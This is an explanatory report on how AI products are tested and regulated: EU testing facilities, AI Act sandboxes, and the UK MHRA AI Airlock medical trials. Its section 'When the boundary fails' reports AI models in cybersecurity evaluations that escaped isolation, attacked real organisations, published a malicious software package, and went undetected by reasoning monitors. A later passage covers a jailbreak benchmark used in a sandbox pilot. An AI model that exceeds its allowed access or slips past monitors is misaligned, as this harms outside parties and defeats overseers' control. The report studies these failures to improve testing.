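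### The EU's testing facilities

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) give small companies access to equipment that few of them own, such as laser trackers and artificial crop rows, through networks of existing laboratories, hospitals and farms. The European Commission lists four: TEF-Health, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing, agrifoodTEF, and CitCom.ai for cities. Each has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and together they have over €220 million. Half the money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and the rest from other public funds or the partners. The Commission counts sites in 16 member states.

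The facilities accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, on a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in normal use). Level 6 is roughly a prototype that works in a realistic setting, and level 8 is roughly a finished system that has passed its tests.

France's national testing laboratory, LNE, which coordinates the French partners in three of the facilities, offers tests in simulation, virtual reality and real environments, as well as cybersecurity tests and help with planning an evaluation. To get a discount, a company must be a private, profit-making start-up or small or medium-sized firm in the EU, with a suitable prototype. TEF-Health provides some services to such firms free of charge, while larger companies pay a set rate. For a physical test like the one at Montoldre, the process is roughly this:

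1. The company picks a service from the facility's catalogue and confirms its eligibility before buying.
2. The company and the laboratory agree on the conditions of the test.
3. The company sends the manuals, then brings the product and someone who can operate it.
4. The laboratory runs the test and writes a technical report.

At Montoldre, that report belongs only to the customer. This probably makes companies more willing to have weak products tested, but it also lets them withhold a bad result. A buyer who hears that a robot "went through a TEF" should ask for the full report.

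Facilities for testing AI in the energy sector are a newer addition. The European Commission's *Energy AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities* describes three projects, EnerTEF, AI-EFFECT and EnergyGuard, which grew out of the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. EnergyGuard offers five facilities and digital twins of electricity networks, hydrogen systems and buildings, which use the MeluXina supercomputer. A company first develops and compares its AI in an "AI Sandbox", then moves it to an "Acceptance Environment" that scores its trustworthiness. The project describes the twins as a way to test in real conditions, but an AI that keeps a twin of a power grid stable has been tested only on a model. The grid's operator would want to know how closely the twin matched the grid during past faults.

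### What completed tests have reported

The published accounts of completed tests are mostly short success stories. agrifoodTEF's *Optronia* describes field tests by the Austrian institute Josephinum Research of a sprayer whose near-infrared sensors find weeds at up to 30 km/h, so it can spray only those. The reported chemical saving is "more than 90%" in one place and "up to 90%" in another. agrifoodTEF's *Spot-on for the Future* covers a similar sprayer from another Austrian company, Farm-ING. The testers recorded where the liquid landed after each application, and reported sprayed spots as small as 35 mm and a reduction in pesticide of up to 90%.

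Neither account states how many fields or passes the testers measured, or what they compared the sprayer with. The herbicide saving depends heavily on how weedy the field is. Where weeds cover 5% of the ground, a perfect sprayer uses 95% less than one that sprays everything, but where they cover 40%, it uses only 60% less. The saving also doesn't measure accuracy, since a sprayer that detected no weeds and sprayed nothing would save 100%. agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of Precision Herbicide Application Systems* also offers hit rates and a comparison of weed control and crop yields with ordinary spraying, from which a farmer could learn much more.

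The accounts from the health facility, TEF-Health, contain fewer results. In *Breathing tracking model evaluation*, a German university tested a camera-based breathing monitor on moving and still people. This is a sensible robustness test because therapists will use the device on restless patients, but the account includes no error rates for either condition. In *Accelerating Urinary Tract Infection Prediction with AI*, engineers reviewed how a Belgian hospital prepares data for its infection predictor and deploys the predictor. They made recommendations, but the account includes no figures.

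TEF-Health's *Success story* describes the facility's first service. LNE examined how Median Technologies, a French company, develops its cancer-imaging software, but did not test the software's performance. It read the company's documents, questioned the team, and gave the company a report on strengths and weaknesses.

Figures on use are also hard to interpret. The European Commission says agrifoodTEF offers more than 200 services, with over 50 in delivery, and has a target of 5,000 companies and other innovators. agrifoodTEF's *Success Stories* lists 22 cases and TEF-Health lists 11, but each facility chooses its own success stories, so readers can't tell from these counts how many products it tested or how many did badly. *Early Perspectives on the Digital Europe Programme* (2025) evaluates the wider programme, looking for example at the technologies its projects cover and the size of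 their consortia. To find out whether the facilities improve products, a researcher would need test results from before and after, including the unsuccessful ones.

### When the boundary fails

An AI agent that works through a computer network has to be isolated from outside systems during testing, and its testers may not notice a gap in that isolation. Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. The company had given its Claude models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in an invented scenario and retrieve a piece of secret information. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

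Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the exercises. Neither company knew about the open connection until late July, about six months after the earliest incident. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real website, which a model attacked. In another, a document contained instructions for employees to install a nonexistent software package. A model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour.

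Anthropic at first saw the incidents mainly as operational failures, but by September it also faulted the models for ignoring signs that the systems were real. The boundary existed only in the prompt. The open internet connection also undermined the measurement, because a model that can search the whole internet for the flag is no longer doing the exercise the testers designed.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers who run models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to follow several practices:

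- Check before every evaluation that the environment connects to nothing except the model.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target may look elsewhere. In one of the incidents, a model scanned roughly 9,000 other targets.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
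- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes outside the limits.

The type of monitor also affects which incidents are detected. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These missed the PyPI incident because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitors also treated this as true. Singh and colleagues warn that a system and its safeguards can share weaknesses of this kind. A monitor that checks network traffic for unexpected connections does not rely on the model's description of its environment.

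Checking the configuration would not have prevented every escape in 2026. Earlier in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Testers can respond with stronger isolation, but a sealed environment also limits what they can conclude. Singh and colleagues give another example, an agent that reliably completes tasks on copies of websites and tools. If nobody has tested whether permission limits would restrain it on real accounts, the evidence for that part of the claim is Absent, and even a high score on the copies does not support using the agent on real accounts.

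## Regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act

In a regulatory sandbox, a developer can ask the supervisory authority legal questions while still building the product. A test environment can show how a system behaves, but not whether the law allows a company to sell it. OncoFlow's developer could ask, for instance, whether the steps on the screen satisfy Article 13, or whether it may test the tool on old patient letters.

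The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, where financial companies tested new products under supervision, with temporary relief from some rules. Singapore, Australia and Bahrain soon followed, and by the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted the idea, according to Buscemi and colleagues in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*.

The AI Act offers companies less relief. It lists no requirements that authorities can waive, although they must use their discretion to support innovation. Buscemi and colleagues expect some companies may be able to postpone duties such as documentation or logging.

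### Who can enter and what the authority does

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states, or to join an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage. Companies take part voluntarily. Article 58 instructs the Commission to write common rules in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, and lists what those rules must ensure:

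- Any provider or prospective provider that meets fair and transparent criteria can enter, and can apply together with a partner such as the hospital that will use the system.
- The authority answers an application within three months.
- Small and medium-sized firms pay nothing, except possibly for exceptional costs.
- The length of the stay suits the project, and the authority can extend it.
- Participation has the same legal effects in every member state.

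The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, methods and timetable. The authority then supervises the work, explains what the law requires, and helps the company identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Because OncoFlow processes patients' letters, the data protection authority would have to take part too. If a significant risk emerges and nobody can reduce it effectively, the supervising authority can suspend the tests or end the company's participation.

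### Real patients, fines and liability

A sandbox may include tests in real conditions, such as a trial of OncoFlow on current patients at one hospital. For such tests, the authority and the company must agree on specific safeguards. Since July 2026, the sandbox plan has included the plan for these tests, so the company no longer needs a separate document.

Companies can also test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, extended this option to AI in products such as medical devices. It also let member states create similar schemes for sectors such as vehicles and aviation. OncoFlow's developer therefore has one less reason to join a sandbox, though it would still have to follow the rules on testing medical devices.

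Inside the sandbox, authorities can't fine a company for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws only if the authority responsible for the law in question actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance. A developer that misused patient letters could still face a fine under data protection law if the data protection authority had not been involved.

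The protection covers only fines. If a wrong suggestion from OncoFlow injured a patient during the trial, the developer would be liable under the ordinary rules, even if it had followed the plan exactly.

### What an exit report is worth

When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority provides, on request, written proof of the activities the company carried out successfully. It also writes an exit report describing those activities, their results and what the participants learned.

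Neither the proof nor the exit report certifies that a system complies with the Act. The proof could accurately record that a company completed a robustness test even if the system performed badly. The company must still complete the conformity assessment, and can use the exit report to support it. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account" and use it to speed up the procedure "to a reasonable extent", but they do not have to accept its findings. Article 57 also does not create the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

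Exit reports are also confidential by default. The authority can publish one only if the company explicitly agrees, and even the Commission needs the company's consent to read it. A hospital should therefore ask the supplier for the full report and check which version of the product it covers. However, national authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or abstracts of those reports, including incidents and lessons learned.

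### Where things stand in December 2026

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get their sandboxes running. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms in its October 2026 update. The high-risk requirements for stand-alone systems take effect four months later. If a sandbox opens on the day of the deadline, a company that applies that day and waits the full three months for an answer would have one month left before it has to comply. A developer of AI in a regulated product, such as OncoFlow, would have until August 2028.

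Few countries seem to have been ready for the original date. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, an April 2026 European Parliament briefing by Marcelin, cites Deirdre Ahern's count from August 2025, when only Spain had a working sandbox. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans, which leaves one of the 27 unaccounted for. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems. There appears to be no more recent count, and other sandboxes may have opened since.

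A count of working sandboxes would leave out some preparatory work. In March 2026, the digital ministry of the German state of Hesse reported on a pilot with Germany's network regulator and federal data protection commissioner (Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation, 2026). The pilot tested the conditions for running AI sandboxes before the country was required to have one.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the implementing act. It published a draft in December 2025 and, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*, took comments until 13 January 2026. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), sent its comments in March. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reported in May that the Commission was still working out the details, and a technical paper from October still refers to a draft. The Digital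 Omnibus has added governance, including the role of data protection authorities, to the subjects the implementing act must cover, so the Commission may have had to revise its draft. Until it finishes, companies can't be sure how the terms in Article 58, such as free entry and EU-wide recognition, will work.

The EU-level sandbox is also still a plan. The Digital Omnibus allows but does not require the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, to set one up. The law firm CMS reported in January 2026 that the proposal envisaged a start in 2028, but the final law gives no date. The sandbox would serve systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. AI in regulated products is one of the exceptions, so OncoFlow, as a medical device, would be excluded.

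A separate agreement, which does not replace the implementing act, covers regulatory sandboxes in general, including those unrelated to AI. The Commission proposed it in September 2026, and *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that member states agreed on the text on 4 December. The agreement recommends clear rules on entry, liability and confidentiality, procedures for stopping harmful experiments, and joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. Divissenko (2026) points out in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that it looks like a modest, non-binding exercise, though he thinks it could help build a shared approach to innovation in Europe.

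### Legal guidance with or without technical tests

Two companies can leave the same sandbox with very different evidence. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish a Core sandbox, which provides legal and procedural guidance, from an Extended sandbox, which adds structured technical tests. This distinction is practical rather than legal, since the AI Act recognises only one kind of sandbox.

In a Core sandbox, OncoFlow's developer might learn whether its tool counts as high-risk, which conformity procedure applies, and what is missing from its documentation, but nobody would necessarily check any test results the developer brought. In an Extended sandbox, independent experts might also measure how often the tool misses a drug allergy or how easily a misleading letter causes errors. Only the exit report from the Extended sandbox would contain new evidence of the tool's performance.

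### A pilot with a data protection assistant

*The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of the Extended kind. EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that prepares for the national sandboxes, ran the pilot and acted as the authority. An Italian start-up had built a language-model chatbot that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, which EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. The chatbot asks questions in English, French or Italian and drafts the assessment from the answers.

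The tester came from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology and used two tests. The first, a public benchmark called StrongReject, uses prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The second, made for the pilot, measured how well the chatbot completed assessments in different languages and with different underlying models.

In the first StrongReject run, a "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. The start-up's product manager and developer added guardrails, and a second run showed an "observable improvement". Legal experts interpreted the remaining risk, and the results went into an appendix to EUSAIR's exit report.

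The start-up fixed a weakness before launch, which is the purpose of a sandbox. But the published account gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell whether successful attacks fell from, say, 40% to 35% or to 2%. It also doesn't report how many harmless requests the new guardrails blocked. The team knew the benchmark before the second run, so some of the improvement might not carry over to new attacks. Testing with new prompts would have been a better check.

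The account gives no results for the second test. For an organisation that wants to buy the chatbot, correct assessments are probably more important than resistance to attacks.

Buscemi and colleagues were also trying out their own software, the Configurator, which is meant to help authorities organise such tests. Results from different tools are hard to compare because each tool uses its own format. The Configurator converts the results into a common format, presents them in a form suited to each group of experts, and compiles a report. The pilot used only some of the Configurator's parts.

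| Part | What it does | Role in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| System profile | A language model drafts a description of the system from a questionnaire | Not used |
| Test engine | Connects to the system and runs the tests | Not used; the team ran the tests separately and imported the results |
| Common data format | Stores results from different tools in the same way | Used |
| Dashboard | Shows the results to each group and collects comments | Used |
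| Report generator | Compiles the results and comments | Used |
| Tamper-evident log | Reveals later changes to the records | No logs produced |

The missing log matters because an authority needs to know that nobody changed the results afterwards. The software calculates a short code from each entry and combines the codes into one. If someone later alters an entry, the combined code no longer matches the authority's copy. Even a working log would not reveal that the tester had used the wrong version of the chatbot. In this pilot, the authority had to trust the imported results.

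The system profile also needs testing. In internal use, the language model that writes it sometimes chose the wrong sector or described the affected groups too vaguely. Users can correct the profile, but nobody has measured how often it is wrong. If OncoFlow's profile left out patients who use interpreters, a tester might not think to measure the error rate for that group.

Technical, legal and domain experts in the pilot interpreted the same results differently. The paper doesn't describe their disagreements, but a tester might, for example, see a low attack rate as a success, while a lawyer might ask whether one of the remaining attacks could expose personal data. Software can include both comments in the report, but someone still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

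### Who chooses the tests

The company knows its product best, so it makes sense to involve it in choosing the tests. But the company also benefits from a favourable report, and it can steer the tester away from tests it expects to fail without falsifying anything. For example, OncoFlow's developer could suggest measuring accuracy on typed letters, where the tool does well, and never mention scanned ones.

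In the arrangement Buscemi and colleagues envision, the technical tester chooses the tests in consultation with the company, and the authority can require a minimum set. The final report lists the tests so that the authority can see what is missing. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't resolve it. The authority can spot a gap only if it knows which tests should be on the list, and an authority without an oncologist might not notice that tests on scanned letters are missing. It would be safer for the authority to set its minimum before the company shares any results.

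The choice of tools can also leave gaps. The Configurator's catalogue has ten sets of tests. Those for language models cover topics such as bias, performance in several languages and resistance to attacks, but only the tests for traditional models cover explainability. A sandbox that relied on this catalogue could examine OncoFlow thoroughly without checking whether the steps it displays reflect how it reached its suggestions.

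### Uneven authorities and weak incentives

Marcelin warns that some national authorities will have more resources than others, and that companies might deliberately choose a less strict sandbox. EU-wide recognition makes this more tempting, because a report from a lenient authority is supposed to have the same legal effects as one from a strict authority. A notified body could notice that a report describes very little testing, but most stand-alone high-risk systems don't need a notified body's assessment. The implementing act could set a common minimum, but Article 58 requires the Commission to leave national authorities as much flexibility as possible.

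Other companies may not see enough reason to join. They would have to show an unfinished product to an authority that keeps its power to take action against them, and they would leave without a certificate. Protection from fines is worth little for requirements that do not apply yet. A start-up without a legal department might still want the free advice, but a large company that employs specialists has less to gain.

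Authorities may also struggle to find the right staff. The pilot involved a technical tester and several legal experts for one chatbot, and OncoFlow would also need people who understand cancer treatment. The EU's testing facilities could supply some of this expertise, and Article 58 requires sandboxes to make involving them easier. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning, based on financial sandboxes, that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

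Marcelin points to studies suggesting that financial sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased investment in the sector. These benefits to companies don't show that the products became safer. The results may also not carry over to the AI Act, because the original UK financial sandbox offered relief from some rules.

The better argument for sandboxes is probably that regulators learn from them. An authority that has watched a dozen developers try to apply a vague requirement should be able to explain it more clearly to everyone else. In December 2025, Spain's authority published guidelines on complying with the Act, drawing on its first experience with the sandbox, and companies that never took part can use them. Even where companies want their exit reports kept private, the annual reports could include anonymous failure rates from before and after each round of changes, so that outsiders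 could judge how much the products improved.

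## Trials of medical AI in the UK's AI Airlock

MHRA has published far more detail about its sandbox trials than EUSAIR has about its pilot with the data protection chatbot. The agency opened the AI Airlock in spring 2024, and OncoFlow was one of the four products that completed the first round. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) includes error counts, sample sizes and survey answers, so readers can check some of the conclusions.

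The Airlock's aim was to find where the UK's rules and guidance fail to deal with AI. The MHRA did not assess whether any of the products complied with the law.

### How the Airlock works

MHRA designed three testing environments, and a product can go through one or more of them:

- Simulation: regulators, clinicians, academics and technical experts discuss set questions about the product in a workshop. The software doesn't have to run.
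- Virtual: the developer runs the product on real or synthetic data, away from any clinic.
- Real-world: the product runs where clinicians would use it, but nobody treats a patient on the basis of its output.

"Real-world testing" was more limited than its name suggests. For the second round, the MHRA defined it as testing with retrospective or synthetic data, and stated that it is not a clinical investigation. None of these trials could show whether patients did better.

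About 40 developers applied to the pilot during a two-week window in autumn 2024. Applicants who wanted virtual or real-world tests had to provide their own data and test environment. The MHRA shortlisted nine and chose five, but one dropped out after going into administration. Because applicants had to be ready for testing, the four that finished were probably better prepared than most medical AI companies.

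MHRA staff helped write the test plans, but they did not see the test datasets or review the products' technical files, some of which did not exist yet. That made sense for a programme meant to expose gaps in regulation. But for a hospital, the results are still the developers' own evidence, even though a regulator published them.

### SmartGuideline and the search for hallucinations

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions about treatment. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a library of trusted documents and a language model writes an answer from the passages found. The library holds guidelines from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, and part of the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on drugs. When the library has nothing relevant, SmartGuideline is supposed to decline to answer.

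AutoMedica compared the system with ChatGPT-4o. Each doctor received a random question drawn from NICE guidance or the formulary and answered it using one of the two systems, without knowing which. Reviewers then checked every response by hand for hallucinations and omissions, where the system gave no answer.

| Round | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
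| Early version | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The plan called for at least 203 answers from each system, but the first round had only 80 from ChatGPT-4o. The gap in hallucinations is still too large to attribute to chance, although ChatGPT-4o's true rate could be from about 2% to 13%. The figure of 413 SmartGuideline answers is also doubtful. MHRA separately reported a count, given at a February 2025 workshop, of 35 omissions in 333 SmartGuideline answers (10.5%). Since 333 and 80 add up to 413, someone may later have mistaken the combined total for SmartGuideline's.

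The second round had enough answers from both systems. SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or seven a day in a service that handles 1,000 questions a day. AutoMedica's risk score made less allowance for this uncertainty. The score multiplies likelihood by severity, and SmartGuideline's hallucinations got the lowest mark for both because none had occurred. That is a reason to lower the likelihood mark, but not the severity mark, which depends on how badly a wrong dose would hurt someone.

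ChatGPT-4o's result was also less alarming than it looks, because only seven of its 23 hallucinations were classed as factual errors. Most of the rest were broadly correct but did not match the source material, or came with a wrong reference. (MHRA calls some of these "faithfulness hallucinations", a term unrelated to whether an explanation is faithful to a model.) Counting only factual errors, SmartGuideline would have 0 and ChatGPT-4o 7, a much smaller difference but still unlikely to be chance. The questions also came from the kind of documents in SmartGuideline's library, whereas doctors in practice will ask about things the library doesn't cover.

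The early version of SmartGuideline omitted information because its strict safety rules made it handle unfamiliar wording poorly. Adding drug data greatly reduced this problem. But even the later version, which could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria" for the same disease. The trial report treats omissions as carrying no clinical risk, since they give the doctor no false information to act on. Participants at the February workshop argued that missing information can sometimes do as much harm as a hallucination. A doctor who reads that SmartGuideline has too little information might reasonably conclude that no guideline exists.

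To measure consistency, AutoMedica ran 1,000 queries ten times each. The answers scored 94% and 97% on two measures of similarity in meaning, and lower on measures of similarity in wording, so most of the variation seemed to be in phrasing. These scores are a weak safety check, because "give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" are almost the same sentence, and an average over 10,000 answers would hide a handful of such pairs. The number of queries that ever received contradictory answers would be more useful.

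Finally, 19 trainee GPs tried the tool in a live session. Of those who rated its answers, 83% found them moderately or strongly explainable. (That percentage fits 15 of 18 people, so one trainee probably didn't answer.) About 28% saw potential for bias, mostly because they thought the guidelines themselves did not represent diverse populations. The trial set no threshold for how much explainability is enough. The MHRA expects the amount needed to vary with a doctor's knowledge, familiarity with the patient and comfort with digital tools.

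### OncoFlow's accuracy and its explanations

OncoFlow's developers trained and tested it on 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients at Barts Health, a group of London hospitals. They used 80% of the reports for training and split the rest between testing and validation. They also compared several language models with a traditional rule-based program, which did badly on both of OncoFlow's tasks.

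| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Extracting facts from reports | Up to 90% accuracy |
| Finding the relevant NICE and European guidelines | 92% accuracy |
| Matching patients to drug treatment protocols | 100% accuracy |

The hallucination rate was 3.4%. MHRA doesn't state how many outputs the rate is based on or what counted as a hallucination, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval or compare it fairly with SmartGuideline's rate of zero.

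If the 90% extraction figure refers to individual facts, and errors are independent, a summary with ten facts would be entirely correct only about 35% of the time. The guideline figure measures whether the tool found the right document, not whether it suggested the right treatment. All the reports came from one hospital group and concerned one type of cancer, so another hospital would still have to check for distribution shift.

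The trial also showed some of the tool's weaknesses. Its output could be unclear when a radiology report suggested that a cancer had spread but the pathology report did not confirm it. For rare tumours, which guidelines barely cover, the model could make confident suggestions without support, so the developers had it flag uncertain outputs for a person to review. If a fact such as tumour grade was missing, the tool wrote "Not Reported" instead of guessing, which seems the right choice even though it leaves the summary incomplete.

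Explainability was the official subject of this trial. The developers used SHAP, a related method called SHAP-IQ, and LIME to rank the clinical features that influenced the outputs. For extraction, distant metastasis and HER2 status (a marker that guides drug choice) ranked highest. For treatment suggestions, LIME ranked lymph node involvement, the location of suspicious nodes and tumour size highest. Clinicians then reviewed whether the outputs were meaningful and trustworthy.

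That is a test of plausibility, and an oncologist would expect all of these features to matter. MHRA reports no test of faithfulness, such as deleting the top-ranked features, randomising the model's weights or planting a known cause. The developers also had the model write out its reasoning, which they found useful for tracing errors, but MHRA describes no check on whether the written steps affected the answers. The trial's hypothesis may have contributed to this gap, since its proposed check for explainability was to look for "clear, comprehensible, and consistent justifications", and an unfaithful explanation can have all three qualities.

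In a survey of 16 clinicians, three quarters rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important, and 15 valued seeing how much weight the model gave each clinical feature. Only three were satisfied with a brief summary. These are stated preferences, so they don't show whether such explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

OncoFlow quotes the guideline passages behind its suggestions, which gives doctors something they can check. This may be both the simplest and the most useful explanation in the trial.

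### Who needs which explanation

The explainability workshop in March 2025 used OncoFlow as its example. MHRA reports a consensus that different groups need different explanations.

| Group | What it needs an explanation for |
|---|---|
| Developers | Understanding how the tool works and fixing it when something goes wrong |
| Regulators | Confirming that it is safe and works as it should |
| Clinicians | Judging whether a suggestion fits accepted medical practice |
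| Patients | Understanding a decision about their health well enough to consent to treatment |

There was less agreement about how much explanation a medical device needs. Academics at the workshop had met some users who would adopt a system on its performance alone and others who insisted on an explanation. The MHRA notes in the pilot report that many devices already in use, including some in high-risk settings, are not fully explainable but are allowed under existing rules. It would be odd to hold a low-risk AI tool to a stricter standard than those devices just because it uses AI.

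Several participants worried that explanations could make clinicians doubt their own judgement when they override the AI, or make people overconfident by giving them a little technical knowledge. Charts from SHAP and LIME also need explaining. Participants wanted the tool to show what information it had left out, since a model that uses only the patient's record can't account for the patient's home life or preferences.

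Another suggestion was to check where several attribution methods agree and whether clinicians find the results plausible, although neither check would show that an explanation is faithful. The workshop had no structured method for analysing the discussion, so its conclusions are best read as informed opinion.

### A language model as judge

Checking thousands of texts by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use a second language model to score them. Philips examined this practice with AutoImpression, an early-stage tool that writes the "impression", the short summary at the end of a radiology report. Philips generated 4,000 synthetic reports from a public database of US hospital records, and a language model acting as judge scored the impressions from 0 to 10 on four criteria. Two certified radiologists then reviewed 70 pairs of reports and impressions and stated whether they agreed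 with each score.

| Criterion | What it means | Radiologists agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The impression is easy to understand | 117 of 140 (84%) |
| Groundedness | The report supports everything in the impression | 109 of 140 (78%) |
| Accuracy | The impression reflects the findings correctly | 105 of 140 (75%) |
| Completeness | The impression leaves out nothing important | 91 of 140 (65%) |

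The judge and the radiologists agreed least on completeness, which is a serious weakness when the tool being assessed writes summaries. The judge tended to confuse completeness with groundedness. Suppose a report mentions a broken rib and a shadow on the lung, but the impression mentions only the rib. The radiologists would call the impression grounded but incomplete, while the judge would also mark it down for groundedness. A developer who saw the low groundedness score might look for invented findings instead of the missing one.

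Even the 84% is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge consistently favoured high scores such as 9. If 80% of the impressions deserved a 9, a program that gave every impression a 9 would be right 80% of the time. The judge also gave higher marks to impressions that included recommendations, whether or not they were appropriate. The radiologists objected to some of these recommendations, such as advice to operate, a decision radiologists do not normally make.

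The human scores were also too inconsistent to serve as a standard for validating the judge. When the radiologists scored the impressions, their agreement with each other was only fair. In a separate exercise, they rated how professional the language of real reports was, and their ratings were negatively correlated (−0.52). The MHRA suggests that they needed more training in applying the scales, and that a ten-point scale was too fine.

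Philips also made a better test by planting errors, such as swapping left and right or deleting a finding, in 20 real and 20 synthetic reports. This produced 200 altered reports with known faults, so the test did not depend on experts agreeing. The MHRA does not say how many planted errors the judge caught, only that the methods need refinement to better identify clinically significant errors.

If the judge and the tool learned from similar data, they may also share blind spots, and the judge will then approve mistakes it would have made itself. According to the MHRA, the hospital database was also in the training data of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model Philips used, so the test material was not new to it. Participants in the explainability workshop asked what a hospital should do when two AI systems disagree, and nobody had a good answer.

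### FAMOS and the problem of setting an alarm

FAMOS, from a company called Newton's Tree, monitors other companies' AI products after a hospital has installed them. Its dashboard tracks three things:

- Input quality, to show whether the data going into the AI have changed. A new scanner or more patients wearing jewellery could affect X-rays, for instance.
- The AI's outputs, to show drift. If a tool that used to flag 10% of X-rays now flags 20%, either the patients or the tool's behaviour has changed.
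- Agreement between the AI and the staff, because a very high or rising rate may mean that people have stopped checking.

The trial used chest X-ray tools at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. Readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more over time, while agreement in Leeds stayed about the same. The Glasgow readers were four trainees, some of whom worked nights and early mornings. The Leeds readers were three radiographers with over ten years' experience each and one trainee, all working office hours.

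MHRA's summary describes this as over-reliance on the AI, but the case study says only that the pattern may suggest automation bias. The analysis was interim and covered 180 reports, whereas the plan had been for about 3,000 patients. One reader could have produced much of the trend. More importantly, MHRA doesn't report whether the suggestions the Glasgow readers accepted were right. Trainees learning to read X-rays would also agree more with an accurate tool over time.

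This ambiguity is one reason why nobody could settle on alarm thresholds. Another is that a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms can miss real changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader normally agrees with the AI on 85% of X-rays and reads 100 a week. An alarm set at 90% would go off by chance about one week in ten, so a hospital with 50 such readers would get about five false alarms a week. Raising the threshold to 95% would nearly eliminate these, but a reader whose underlying agreement had risen to 90% would then set off the alarm only about one week in seventeen.

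The right setting depends on how much harm a missed problem would do and how many alerts staff can investigate, so a statistical formula can't determine it. It also depends on who has to respond. Workshop participants reported that manufacturers and hospitals each complain about a lack of engagement from the other, and that a warning could go unanswered because nobody is clearly responsible for it. The MHRA recommends that clinicians and technical experts set thresholds together, perhaps with a lower level that triggers closer monitoring and a higher one that triggers intervention.

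### Phase 2 and the limits of controlled tests

The second round attracted 51 applications. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), published in June, covers the seven products selected. Only three went through virtual and real-world tests, and the other four took part in workshops.

| Product | What it does | Main question | Tested on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts notes and letters from consultations | Does it stay within its stated purpose? | Yes |
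| Nu & Aegis | Advises and monitors people who are losing weight | When does a wellness product become a medical device? | No |
| Safe Summarisation | Writes hospital discharge summaries | How can NHS England monitor and update it safely? | Yes |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for bowel cancer | Which measures of performance are suitable? | Yes |
| Octopath | Finds signs of cancer in tissue slides | How should testers validate it across cancers? | No |
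| Eye2Gene | Helps identify genetic eye diseases | How can anyone monitor a tool with so few patients? | No |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | Does it work equally well on all skin tones? | No |

The MHRA concludes that controlled testing does not reproduce real-world performance well enough. The best evidence comes from TORTUS, whose developers tried two safeguards. The "Shell" compares each piece of a draft note with the transcript and removes or corrects anything the transcript does not support. The "Context Guardrail" checks what the doctor types and is meant to block instructions outside the product's purpose, such as requests for a diagnosis. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives the share of notes containing unsupported material that could influence a clinical decision.

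| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

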